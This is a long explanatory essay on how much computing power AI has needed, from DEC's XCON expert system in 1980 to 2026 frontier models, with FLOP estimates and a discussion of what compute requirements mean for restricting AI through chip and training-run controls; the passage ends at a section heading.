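# How much computing power capable AI has needed, from the expert system XCON to today's frontier models, and what that means for restricting AI

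## What is being compared, and why it bears on restricting AI

Compute is the number of arithmetic or logical operations a computer performs for a task and, more loosely, the hardware that performs them. AI programs have differed enormously in how much compute they use. In 1980, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which parts a customer's order needed. One order took about two and a half minutes of a single mainframe's time. The largest training run behind a recent AI model took an estimated 10^27 operations. The amount of compute AI needs affects how much it costs, who can afford to build it, and whether governments could restrict it.

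If anyone could build and run a dangerously capable program on an office computer, restricting it would mean policing the software on every such machine. It would also mean policing ideas, since a programmer would need only a published method. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why this tends to fail. People can copy data and algorithms very easily, and removing the original leaves the copies in place. Their example is RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to keep out of general use in the 1970s.

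Now suppose the same program needs thousands of specialized chips. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and needs a large building and a power contract. Sastry and colleagues argue that such hardware can be detected and counted, that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and that very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could visit every data center with a power capacity above 100 megawatts, since there were only about 140 worldwide in 2023, according to an estimate the paper cites.

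*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that rules of this sort would apply to chip factories and data centers, not laptops. It cites an estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could do in secret. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) argues that hopes of regulating human-level AI look reasonable if it runs only on thousands of high-end chips, but much less reasonable if one gaming PC is enough.

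The argument has limits even where the chips are scarce. Some data centers may be underground or inside other industrial plants, and finding one does not reveal what its computers are doing. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a specialized system can be dangerous with little compute, so monitoring chips helps only against abilities that need a lot of them.

### Rules written by people, parameters fitted to data

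XCON was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules, written down from human experts, to a narrow task. Its knowledge base holds the rules and the facts of the case, and its inference engine applies the rules to the facts. A rule for configuring computers might be "if the order contains a disk drive and no controller for it, then add a controller." The engine finds the rules whose "if" part matches the current facts, picks one, and carries out its "then" part. It then checks the rules again, because the new fact may have made others applicable, and stops when none apply. This takes modest computing power. The hard part was getting the knowledge out of busy experts and into rules.

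Instead of such rules, a neural network has a long series of multiplications and additions, whose coefficients, called parameters or weights, are set by training rather than by hand. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. A language model trains mostly by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to make.

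The demand for chips comes from deep learning, the use of large neural networks, more than from AI as such. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning needs unusually large amounts of compute compared with older techniques such as classical planning, and that studying it biases their analysis toward finding compute important. They defend the choice on the ground that deep learning now dominates.

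Training compute is all the operations used to produce a finished model from data. Running compute, also called inference compute, is what the finished system uses to do a task. XCON had no training compute in this sense, because people did the equivalent work by writing its rules. It is therefore fairer to compare the two and a half minutes of mainframe time XCON spent on an order with the computing a finished model does for one job than with the 10^27 operations used to train a model.

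*Transformative AI and Compute*, an early survey of the subject, notes that published figures for training compute usually cover only the final run. Developers also make trial runs to choose a design, so the total can be a good deal higher.

### Counting operations

The standard unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, meaning one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The amount of computation in a job is counted in FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so the same job can take a second on one machine and a year on another.

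The usual measure of speed for computers of the 1970s and 1980s was MIPS, millions of instructions per second, but it was unreliable. In the 1980s the industry rated other machines against the VAX-11/780. According to *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook, everyone took the VAX for a 1-MIPS computer for four years, until Joel Emer, an engineer at its manufacturer, measured it under a realistic load and got 0.5 MIPS.

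Converting instructions into FLOP adds more error. An instruction may do no arithmetic, only compare two symbols or fetch a number from memory. But a single floating-point division can take several operations on a machine that has no divide instruction. *MFLOPS as a Performance Metric*, from the same textbook, points out that compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, score close to zero on any floating-point measure, however fast the computer. A program that matches rules would score about the same. Modern AI chips add to the problem because much of their advertised speed comes from using shorter, less precise numbers.

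The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research center at Oxford, compared the two measures across many machines in a 2008 study of brain emulation. They correlated fairly well, at 0.79 on logarithmic scales, but the conversion factor varied by at least two orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of ten either side of the middle. It is therefore reasonable to count one old instruction as one FLOP and expect to be off by about a factor of ten. An error of that size matters little in a comparison that spans a dozen orders of magnitude, though it would be too large for comparing two computers from 1985.

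For language models, a simple calculation gives the count. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the two rules of thumb that estimates commonly use. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

- producing one token takes about 2 × N FLOP
- training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP

The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when a token passes forward through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error. That pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one because, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains, the computer must separately calculate the effects of changing the weights and of changing the inputs to each layer. Training therefore takes about six operations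 per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

Training a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20, FLOP. Generating a 500-token answer takes 2 × 10^9 × 500, or 10^12, FLOP. Carlsmith gives the V100, a data-center chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, a capacity of about 10^14 FLOP/s. At that rate, which real workloads seldom reach, one V100 would finish the training in two weeks and the answer in a hundredth of a second. A 1-MIPS computer, at one instruction per FLOP, would need about twelve days for the answer and nearly four million years for the training, assuming it could store a billion parameters.

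The rules ignore most of the computation in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, in a model that represents each token with 8,000 numbers, it adds about 4 percent to the rules' estimate for a 4,000-token text and roughly doubles the estimate for a 100,000-token text. Some newer designs send each token through only part of the network, so N should count only the parameters in use. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how performance grows with scale, still uses the factor of six but adds explicit terms for attention.

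Dividing one rule by the other cancels N and shows that training takes as much compute as producing 3 × D tokens. The small model above could write 60 billion tokens, or 120 million answers, before running it had used as much compute as training it. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip most AI uses) to train and only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

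Barnett concludes that a government wanting to restrain dangerous AI should stop it from being trained. A trained model's parameters fit in about a terabyte of storage, and no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Governments would also have to monitor small clusters rather than huge ones, because running a single copy doesn't take the thousands of chips needed to serve millions of users.

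### Three meanings of "required"

The statement "This model required 10^25 FLOP" usually reports only how much computation a developer used, not how much the ability needs. It shows that the amount was enough with that developer's methods and data. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is strictly necessary. The same result can take orders of magnitude more computation one way than another. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* illustrates this with a laptop, which can multiply two numbers directly or by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor.

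Developers have ordinary reasons to use more compute than the minimum. They usually want the best model they can get, and the last improvements take a lot of compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that ten times the compute lowered a language model's prediction error by only about 11 percent. A developer who accepted slightly worse predictions could avoid using most of that compute, though prediction error doesn't show exactly which practical abilities would be lost. Developers may also train a smaller model for longer than is most compute-efficient.

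A different quantity is the least computing power that known methods would need to reach a given ability. This is what someone starting today would need if they used the most efficient method available and weren't trying to outdo anyone. It falls as researchers find better methods and better data, a decline called algorithmic progress.

The last amount is the least computing power that any method could need, including methods nobody has thought of, and nobody knows what it is. Carlsmith notes that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble how the brain or current AI does it, so neither directly shows this minimum. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes about the lowest guess in circulation, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent intelligence onto a 286, a chip from 1982,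 and that human researchers might get close to doing it on a home computer from 1995 after a century or a thousand years. The essay finds no written argument for either claim and doubts the one about the 286, because handling live video alone would exceed the chip's speed and its 16 megabytes of addressable memory look too small to hold what a person knows.

Whether a restriction works depends on the two minimums, because a violator doesn't need to use as much compute as the original developer did. A compute threshold, for example, prohibits training above some number of FLOP. It keeps a dangerous ability out of reach only while the least compute that any known method needs to produce that ability is above the threshold. If this known minimum falls below the threshold, the rule can still stop the largest runs but miss the dangerous one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*,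 call the level at which a policy stops being effective its "enforcement breaking point". Barnett thinks compute-based control as a whole probably becomes infeasible at some point as the known minimum falls, for instance if one consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The least compute that any method could need limits how far the known minimum can fall, and so determines whether a restriction could in principle last or would only delay the dangerous ability.

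*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would limit the FLOP in a training run and also restrict research into AI algorithms. The research limit, which can otherwise look excessive, is there to keep the known minimum of computing power from falling. The draft acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that training at any fixed scale will produce more capable models in later years.

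*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that some dangers depend on an absolute level of ability. If a program can design a pandemic, it can do so whether or not a better program exists elsewhere, and the owners of the better one may not use it for defense. This is a reply to the objection that compute requirements matter little, since whoever has the most chips will always have the most capable AI and can keep everyone else in check. The reply seems right for this class of danger, and it means that the compute needed for a fixed ability matters more to restriction than the compute used at the frontier, which is the figure people usually quote.

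Most of the available data show how much computing power AI systems have used. They come from XCON's records, databases of training runs, and figures for running finished systems. Studies that track how much computing power a fixed ability takes provide evidence of the least known to be enough, while theory and the brain offer some hints about the least that any method could need. The history of hardware controls and models of proposed limits help show how much a government can restrict AI, given the chips it needs.

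## What XCON's own records show

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer that filled at least one large cabinet. Customers chose its parts from a list of about 420, so most of the machines sold were one of a kind. Before assembly, somebody had to check each order for missing parts and decide where everything went, down to which circuit board sat in which slot and which cable joined which drives. DEC tried three times to automate this work with ordinary programs and failed. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, blame the failures at least partly on programming methods that made it hard to see how the pieces of knowledge interacted or to add new ones.

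John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the fourth program and called it R1. DEC called it XCON and began using it regularly in January 1980. That April, McDermott's paper *R1* (1980) gave the number of steps and processor time for each of 20 orders, which is enough to estimate the program's running compute directly.

### How the program avoided search

XCON had 772 rules in April 1980. Of these, 480 held knowledge about configuring computers, and the rest handled routine tasks such as counting parts and printing diagrams. A database described each part by about eight properties, such as its voltage or its number of ports. A separate working memory held the facts of the current order. This memory started empty and averaged about 500 items during a run.

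McDermott calls each round of matching, choosing and applying a rule a recognize-act cycle. Applying a rule usually added, changed or deleted an item in working memory. One of the rules in the report assigns disk drives to a massbus, a channel that connects drives to the processor. It applies if:

- the current subtask is distributing devices among the massbuses
- there is a single-port disk drive with no massbus yet
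- no dual-port disk drive is still waiting for one
- the program has worked out how many devices each massbus should carry
- some massbus already has a disk drive and should take more
- the program knows which cable would connect the new drive to the previous one

If all six conditions hold, XCON assigns the drive to that massbus. The third condition is needed because dual-port drives, which connect to two massbuses, have to come before single-port drives on the channel. XCON waits until the dual-port drives are in place so that it doesn't have to undo the assignment later.

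Several rules often matched at once, and XCON then applied the most specific one. For example, an ordinary rule put a power supply into a cabinet. If the module that needed power was a unibus adaptor (the unibus was a second channel, for slower devices), a special rule also required a particular voltage regulator. Both rules then matched, and XCON applied the special one. Much of the program's knowledge consisted of exceptions like this.

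McDermott explains that XCON did little searching because, at almost every step, the facts in working memory were enough to pick an acceptable next step, and because the steps were ordered so that each one affected only parts of the layout not yet settled. XCON therefore rarely had to go back and undo a failed choice. Human configurers, especially novices, backtracked more often.

The exception was fitting circuit boards into the unibus cabinets, which resembles packing boxes of different sizes into a van in a preferred order. Nobody knew how to do this without trial and error. XCON still found an acceptable arrangement on the first try for 18 of the 20 orders. The other two took three tries each. They had 99 parts each and took 1,864 and 1,900 rule firings, compared with 1,113 for an order with 97 parts. The difference in processor time was only about half a minute.

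Without the knowledge in the rules, the task would have been hopeless on any computer. McDermott later estimated that each of the roughly 1,000 steps offered three possible paths on average, which gives about 10^477 sequences. Many of them would presumably have led to acceptable layouts, so a blind search wouldn't have needed to try them all, but the number gives some idea of how much computation a few hundred rules could replace.

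### From minutes to instructions

The 20 orders had an average of 88 parts. XCON needed an average of 1,056 rule firings and 2.48 minutes of processor time to configure an order, including 0.72 minutes to produce the output. The smallest order, with 54 parts, took 1.10 minutes, and the largest, with 142 parts, took 5.20. XCON ran on a DEC mainframe, a PDP-10 with the KL processor. The program occupied 412 pages of memory, or a little under a megabyte at the usual page size of 512 36-bit words.

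A table of machine speeds that circulated with the benchmarks of Kashtan (1981) gives the KL an average of 1.9 MIPS on non-arithmetic work that includes fetching data from memory. This is the closest match to what XCON did, which was mostly comparing symbols. The estimate for one order is then

2.48 minutes × 60 seconds × 1.9 million instructions per second ≈ 2.8 × 10^8 instructions.

The KL's peak speed in the table is 3 MIPS, so an order is unlikely to have taken more than about 4.5 × 10^8 instructions. Each rule firing took around 270,000 instructions, presumably nearly all of them to find which rules matched. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, an order took about 1/3,500 of the compute that a one-billion-parameter language model uses to write a 500-token answer.

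By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a short teaching page. If each order took as much computation as the average order in 1980, the total is about 2 × 10^13 instructions. A current AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so it would perform that many in 0.02 seconds.

This compares amounts of computation and doesn't predict how fast such a chip would run XCON. AI chips are fast at multiplying large blocks of numbers, and a program that compares symbols and branches on the results would leave most of that capacity idle. One core of an ordinary modern processor, at something like 10^10 instructions a second, is a fairer comparison and would take about 40 minutes to process all 80,000 orders.

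The larger uncertainty is that the program kept changing. McDermott's 1981 article *The Formative Years* tracks the average time per order over the first year and a half. The last column below is the time multiplied by 1.9 MIPS for the KL or 0.8 MIPS for the VAX, both from the same table of speeds.

| Stage | Computer | CPU minutes per order | Instructions per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1979 | PDP-10 KL | 2.5 | 2.8 × 10^8 |
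| June 1980, larger orders | PDP-10 KL | 4 | 4.6 × 10^8 |
| After a second pass for incomplete orders | PDP-10 KL | 5 | 5.7 × 10^8 |
| From August 1980 | VAX-11/780 | 15 | 7.2 × 10^8 |
| Expected after rewriting the rule interpreter and compiler | VAX-11/780 | 1.5 | 7.2 × 10^7 |

The last row is a forecast from timing tests. DEC thought 15 minutes was far too slow and wanted less than two. The interpreter, the software that ran the rules, was written in Lisp, the usual language for AI research. Charles Forgy, the interpreter's principal designer, rewrote it in BLISS, a language much closer to the machine's own instructions. The new version was expected to run the same rules ten times as fast on the same computer.

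Kashtan's benchmarks make a saving that large plausible. On a VAX-11/780, a simple image-processing program took 2.5 seconds in BLISS and 41 seconds in compiled Lisp. Kashtan attributed the difference to the BLISS version keeping its data in the processor's registers, while the Lisp version kept everything in memory, which is slower to reach.

All the estimates in the table are within a factor of ten of each other. Later versions of XCON had several times as many rules and handled more complicated computers. The extra rules probably added little computation, because Forgy's matching method kept the time per cycle almost independent of the number of rules, but more complicated orders would still have needed more cycles. If the average order over the program's life took ten times the 1980 figure, the 80,000 orders would have taken 2 × 10^14 instructions in total, or 0.2 seconds of the AI chip's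 capacity.

### Where the cost lay

McDermott began in December 1978 with five or six days of lessons in configuration and two manuals. The first version took about three person-months to build and could configure simple orders. At that point he thought he had most of the relevant knowledge. When XCON began to process more complex orders, it made mistakes that baffled DEC's experts, who then named conditions they had never mentioned. These usually seemed obvious once stated. The experts could easily describe what they normally did, but they struggled to list the exceptions on demand.

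For about four months, McDermott showed experts the program's output and asked them what was wrong. For each mistake, he found the rule responsible and asked the expert what they would have done instead and how they would have known to do it. He then copied the rule and added the missing condition. These manual corrections, which took the place of training compute, nearly tripled the program's knowledge of configuration.

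In October and November 1979, DEC tested whether XCON could replace its human configurers. Six experts examined its output for 50 orders and found 12 faulty pieces of knowledge, which McDermott corrected. According to his 1981 account, the experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest, which adds up to 58 hours for the group. The computer needed about two hours for all 50 orders, at 2.48 minutes each.

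The whole project had taken less than one person-year by then, but most of the work came afterwards. DEC planned a group of 12 people to look after the program. The five who would maintain the rules needed about three months each to become proficient in the rule language. Polit, one of DEC's own AI specialists, says in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the group had no expertise in AI and needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. DEC later set up a 14-week course for such staff, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system.

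The number of rules grew because DEC kept releasing new products and giving XCON more to do. There were about 850 rules at the end of 1980 and 2,500 by the time of Polit's 1984 article. Bobrow and colleagues give about 3,500 for 1986, by which time DEC and Carnegie Mellon had put more than 50 person-years into the program. Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. They judged the program's performance satisfactory but said it was increasingly hard to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language to make changes easier. For 1989, *Modeling Object Oriented Constraint Programs in Z* gives 17,000 rules and 31,000 components, though other counts for that year are closer to 10,000.

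By comparison, 80,000 orders at 1.5 minutes each come to 2,000 hours of machine time, or less than three months on one VAX-11/780. Kashtan put the price of a small 780 system at about $140,000 in 1981. The 2,000 hours leave out the computing that the developers used for testing, which nobody seems to have recorded. That computing would have to be many times larger to rival 50 person-years of skilled work.

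A restriction on computing power would therefore have done very little to limit programs like XCON. The United States did control exports of the VAX, but a company that already owned one had all the hardware it needed to run such a program. It would have lacked the rules and people who knew how to get them from experts.

### How well it worked, and what it saved

Between the end of the 1979 test and April 1980, XCON configured more than 300 orders, and experts found all but nine of the results acceptable, or about 97 percent. But from May to December 1980, as more of DEC's plants began to use the program, staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. McDermott divides the causes fairly evenly among five classes. Two of these, errors in the input and misunderstandings by whoever filed the report, were not the program's fault. The other three, faulty rules, missing rules and wrong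 descriptions of parts, would have affected roughly a quarter of orders if each report concerned one problem. In retrospect, McDermott thought the program had been tried on only a tiny fraction of the possible orders when it passed its test.

The later figures are better but don't all measure the same thing. The Middlesex page gives an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent by 1986. Bobrow and colleagues say that XCON configured more than 97 percent of the VAX-11 orders DEC received, which measures the share of orders it handled, not its accuracy.

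Estimates of the savings differ more. The Middlesex page gives $25 million a year, while Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook gives $40 million for 1986. Neither source includes a calculation. XCON could plausibly have saved DEC a lot of money, because customers paid only once their machines worked, and a missing part could delay that. But *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use* (Sviokla, 1989) observes that little of the research on such systems had evaluated how they affected the performance of the organizations using them. It seems safe to conclude from these figures only that XCON was worth far more to DEC than the computer time it used.

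### Was XCON typical?

There is less evidence about other expert systems, and it mostly covers which computers they ran on. Little of it covers how long they took. Polit says that much of the work on expert systems in the 1970s was done on the DECsystem-10 and its successor, the DECsystem-20, which were in the same family as XCON's PDP-10. Both of the main Lisp dialects of the time came from these machines. One of them, Interlisp, was used to write Prospector, a system for evaluating mineral deposits.

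Stanford researchers developed Mycin, which diagnosed infections, and Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules. Medical AI researchers there shared a computing facility called SUMEX-AIM. The *SUMEX Annual Report Year 11* (1984) lists many projects and the equipment they used, including a DECsystem 2060, a smaller 2020 and a shared VAX. The 2060 had a KL processor.

The speed of these machines limits how much computation the programs could have used. A KL running at 1.9 MIPS executes about 7 × 10^9 instructions in an hour and 1.6 × 10^11 in a day. A Mycin consultation with sole use of the machine for an hour would have used about 25 times as much computation as an average XCON order, but such access would have been rare on a shared computer. Mycin probably needed much less. Bobrow and colleagues describe its chains of reasoning as short, like those of most expert systems. Dendral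 had to search a very large number of candidate structures, and its programmers wrote much of its knowledge directly into the code to make it fast enough.

By the mid-1980s, personal computers were becoming powerful enough for this kind of work. Intel's 286 processor ran at about 1 MIPS in the first desktop machines that used it, roughly the speed of a VAX-11/780. Memory was tighter, because the standard PC operating system gave programs at most 640 kilobytes, less than XCON had occupied in 1980. Companies sold tools for building small expert systems on PCs. In 1985 NASA began developing CLIPS, a rule language similar to the one used for XCON. It wrote CLIPS in the ordinary programming language C, partly because Lisp-based tools needed expensive hardware.

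Hardware did hold back some other expert systems. Schlumberger, an oil services company, built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements from boreholes. According to Bobrow and colleagues, its first version, from 1980, consisted of 245 kilobytes of Lisp on a DEC 2020 and 450 kilobytes of Fortran on a VAX. It was too slow and unwieldy to be worth using, and the company didn't finish a new version until 1983. Systems that reasoned from first principles, such as one that diagnosed faults in electronic circuits by working out how the components behave, were usually too slow for anything except research.

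XCON is therefore representative of one class of program, in which people supply a large amount of specific knowledge and the computer takes short steps. It is also the best-known success. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* says that for several years XCON was the only expert system in commercial use by which companies could judge the technology. A system that needed a hundred times more computing would probably not have reached a factory in 1980, so it would have left no comparable record. XCON shows that one useful ability needed very little compute, and the ceiling on shared machines suggests the same for some others, but we can't infer much from either about abilities that nobody managed to produce at the time.

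### Projects that wanted faster machines

Many people working on AI in the 1980s did think they needed better hardware. The most direct response was the Lisp machine, a workstation with a processor designed to run Lisp quickly. It addressed the inefficiency that Kashtan measured on the VAX. Bobrow and colleagues thought DEC might not have needed to rewrite XCON's software in BLISS if it had had the Lisp machines available in 1986. But XCON had already got most of the same benefit from better software on an ordinary computer. By the end of the decade, general-purpose workstations had become fast and cheap enough to destroy most of the market for Lisp machines.

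Polit mentions Japan's Fifth Generation project as one reason for the wave of American corporate interest in expert systems. The Japanese government started the project in 1982 to build parallel computers that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second. XCON fired about seven rules a second on the PDP-10. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since each rule firing involved many small matching steps, but the target was clearly far beyond what a program like XCON required. The project produced working parallel machines but found few practical uses for them, and ordinary processors improved quickly in the meantime.

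DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began its Strategic Computing program in 1983. The program funded new parallel computers and applications, including a vehicle that would drive itself cross-country. The case for more hardware was stronger for the vehicle because it had to interpret a stream of camera images as it moved, and each image contained many thousands of numbers to process before any steering rule could apply.

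Faster computers alone also could not have made XCON's rule-based method work for seeing. DEC's experts could say what was wrong with a VAX layout once they saw it, and McDermott could turn the answer into a rule. People recognize a road without being able to say how, so programmers had no expert to get the rules from. The methods that eventually worked for such tasks learned from examples, and the computing they used appears in the records of training runs.

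## What databases of training runs show, 1950 to 2026

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains the main public database of AI models and the compute used to train them. It goes back to 1950 and covers more than 3,700 models. Developers seldom publish a model's training compute, so Epoch's staff usually estimate it from other facts, such as the size of the network or the number of chips. An entry's reliability depends on which facts were available.

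### How to estimate a training run

Training compute is easiest to establish when the developer publishes it. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024. Anyone can check this figure, because Meta also published the number of parameters (405 billion) and training tokens (15.6 trillion). The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the same total. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what the developer counted, such as whether the total includes trial runs.

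The same rule can be used to estimate training compute when a developer gives only the number of parameters and the amount of data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which required about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Image-processing networks need a more careful count because they apply each weight at many positions in the image.

The third method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed the chips reach in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

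*AI and Compute*, a 2018 study for OpenAI by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, used two methods to estimate the computation needed to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 started the deep learning boom. The first method counts operations, starting with the roughly 0.72 billion multiplications, each with an addition, in one forward pass. Doubling this for the additions, tripling it to include the backward pass, and multiplying by 1.2 million images and 90 passes through them gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The second method uses training time, which was five to six days on two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each. At an assumed utilization of one third, that comes to 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

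Two estimates will rarely agree so well when a company does not disclose the details. The length of the run and the type of chip can be much harder to estimate than utilization. According to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online comment on an essay about AI efficiency, utilization has varied by less than a factor of two across large training runs over six years.

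Estimates of the computing power used to train GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, depend heavily on assumptions about training time and numerical precision. In *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Lü (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas data center for pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. If OpenAI used exactly 100,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s (about right for Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips), at 40 percent utilization, a two-month run would come to 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a six-month run to 1.6 × 10^27. If OpenAI did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the same chips could have performed up to twice as many operations.

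OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without publishing its size or the hardware used to train it. According to unofficial reports, training took about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, and the model used about 280 billion parameters per token and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. The hardware figures and the model and data figures both imply roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but they came from the same leak, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent.

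Sometimes a model's training compute can be estimated only from its cost. In March 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This corrected something Mollick had published, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the correction on his blog. If the training run cost $30 million and used H100 GPUs rented at $2 an hour each, at 40 percent utilization, it took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Other reasonable assumptions would make the estimate several times higher or lower.

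Reinforcement learning has made training compute harder to estimate. In this later phase of training, the model attempts tasks, and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. The model must generate each attempt before it can be trained on it, which takes 2 × N FLOP per token on top of the usual training compute, where N is the number of parameters. Developers seldom publish how many tokens this phase used, so an estimate based on parameters and pretraining data can miss a large part of the total.

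### From the perceptron to GPT-6 Astra

The table gives rounded estimates for ten systems that learned from data. Later researchers estimated the figures for the oldest systems by counting the operations from published descriptions.

| System | Year | What it learned to do | Training FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1958 | Tell simple shapes apart | 7 × 10^5 | Later count of operations |
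| Neocognitron | 1980 | Recognize a few written characters | 2 × 10^8 | Later count of operations |
| NETtalk | 1987 | Pronounce English text | 3 × 10^10 | Network size and data |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | Read handwritten digits | 3 × 10^12 | Network size and data |
| AlexNet | 2012 | Label photographs | 5 × 10^17 | Two methods that agree |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Write text | 3 × 10^23 | Network size and data |
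| GPT-4 | 2023 | Converse, write code, pass exams | 2 × 10^25 | Unofficial reports |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | Similar to GPT-4 | 4 × 10^25 | Developer's figure |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Solve harder problems step by step | 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Carry out long tasks in ordinary software | 9.4 × 10^26 | Outside estimate |

The unit fits the first row badly because Frank Rosenblatt, the perceptron's inventor, built a version in which electric motors turned dials that served as the weights. The figure is therefore an estimate of the operations a computer would have needed to do the same.

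Kunihiko Fukushima published the Neocognitron in 1980, the year XCON went into regular use. Training the Neocognitron took about as much computation as XCON used to configure one order.

NETtalk is the best-documented of the 1980s systems for this purpose. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg showed it seven letters of text at a time, and it had to produce the sound of the middle one. A person had transcribed the training text into sounds, so the program could compare its answer with the right one and adjust its roughly 18,600 weights. After about 50,000 words, or some 250,000 letters, it got 95 percent of the sounds right on the text it had trained on and 78 percent on new text. The estimate is then

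6 × 18,600 × 250,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP,

or as much as XCON used for a hundred orders.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained networks like this on a VAX-11/780, the model of computer that XCON configured. They reported that a network with 10,000 weights processed about two letters a second in training, so NETtalk would have needed two or three days. To produce speech, they sent its output to DEC's speech synthesizer, DECtalk. DECtalk also had its own hand-written rules for turning letters into sounds, and at this scale a network that learned from examples did not yet pronounce text as well as those rules did.

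A 1980s researcher with unlimited access to the best hardware could have used more computation than the early systems did, but not as much as AlexNet. The Cray-2, among the fastest supercomputers of 1985, had a peak of about 1.9 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Running at that peak for a year, it would have performed 6 × 10^16 operations, an eighth of what AlexNet used. The small numbers in the early rows therefore reflect how much computing power researchers could get at least as much as how much their methods could have used.

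### XCON against a frontier run

XCON used about 2 × 10^13 instructions up to 1986, or perhaps ten times that. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra is about 50 trillion times as large, or 5 trillion times with the higher figure for XCON.

The comparison mixes two quantities. XCON's total is the compute used to run it for six years, while GPT-6 Astra's is the compute OpenAI used before the model did any work for a customer. Counting operations also leaves out the human labor that took the place of training for XCON.

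XCON had no training run, but NETtalk, a learning system from the same decade, did, so its training can be compared directly with a modern model's. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 3 × 10^16 times as much compute as training NETtalk. This ratio is several hundred times larger than the one for XCON, because NETtalk's whole training run used far less computation than XCON did over its working life. 1980s AI therefore looks small even when only training runs are compared.

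Neither ratio measures how much more computation a given ability needs today. GPT-6 Astra can do many things that NETtalk and XCON could not, and a modern program that only pronounced English or only configured a VAX would need far less than 10^26 FLOP.

The cost of a training run also grew far less than the ratios suggest. A VAX-11/780 at Kashtan's price of $140,000, spread over three years, cost about $130 a day, so NETtalk's run used perhaps $350 worth of machine time. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, a run of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $1.3 billion. The larger run would cost roughly four million times as much and use 3 × 10^16 times as much computation. Nearly all the rest of the increase in computation came from a roughly ten-billion-fold fall in the price of an operation.

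### How fast the numbers have grown

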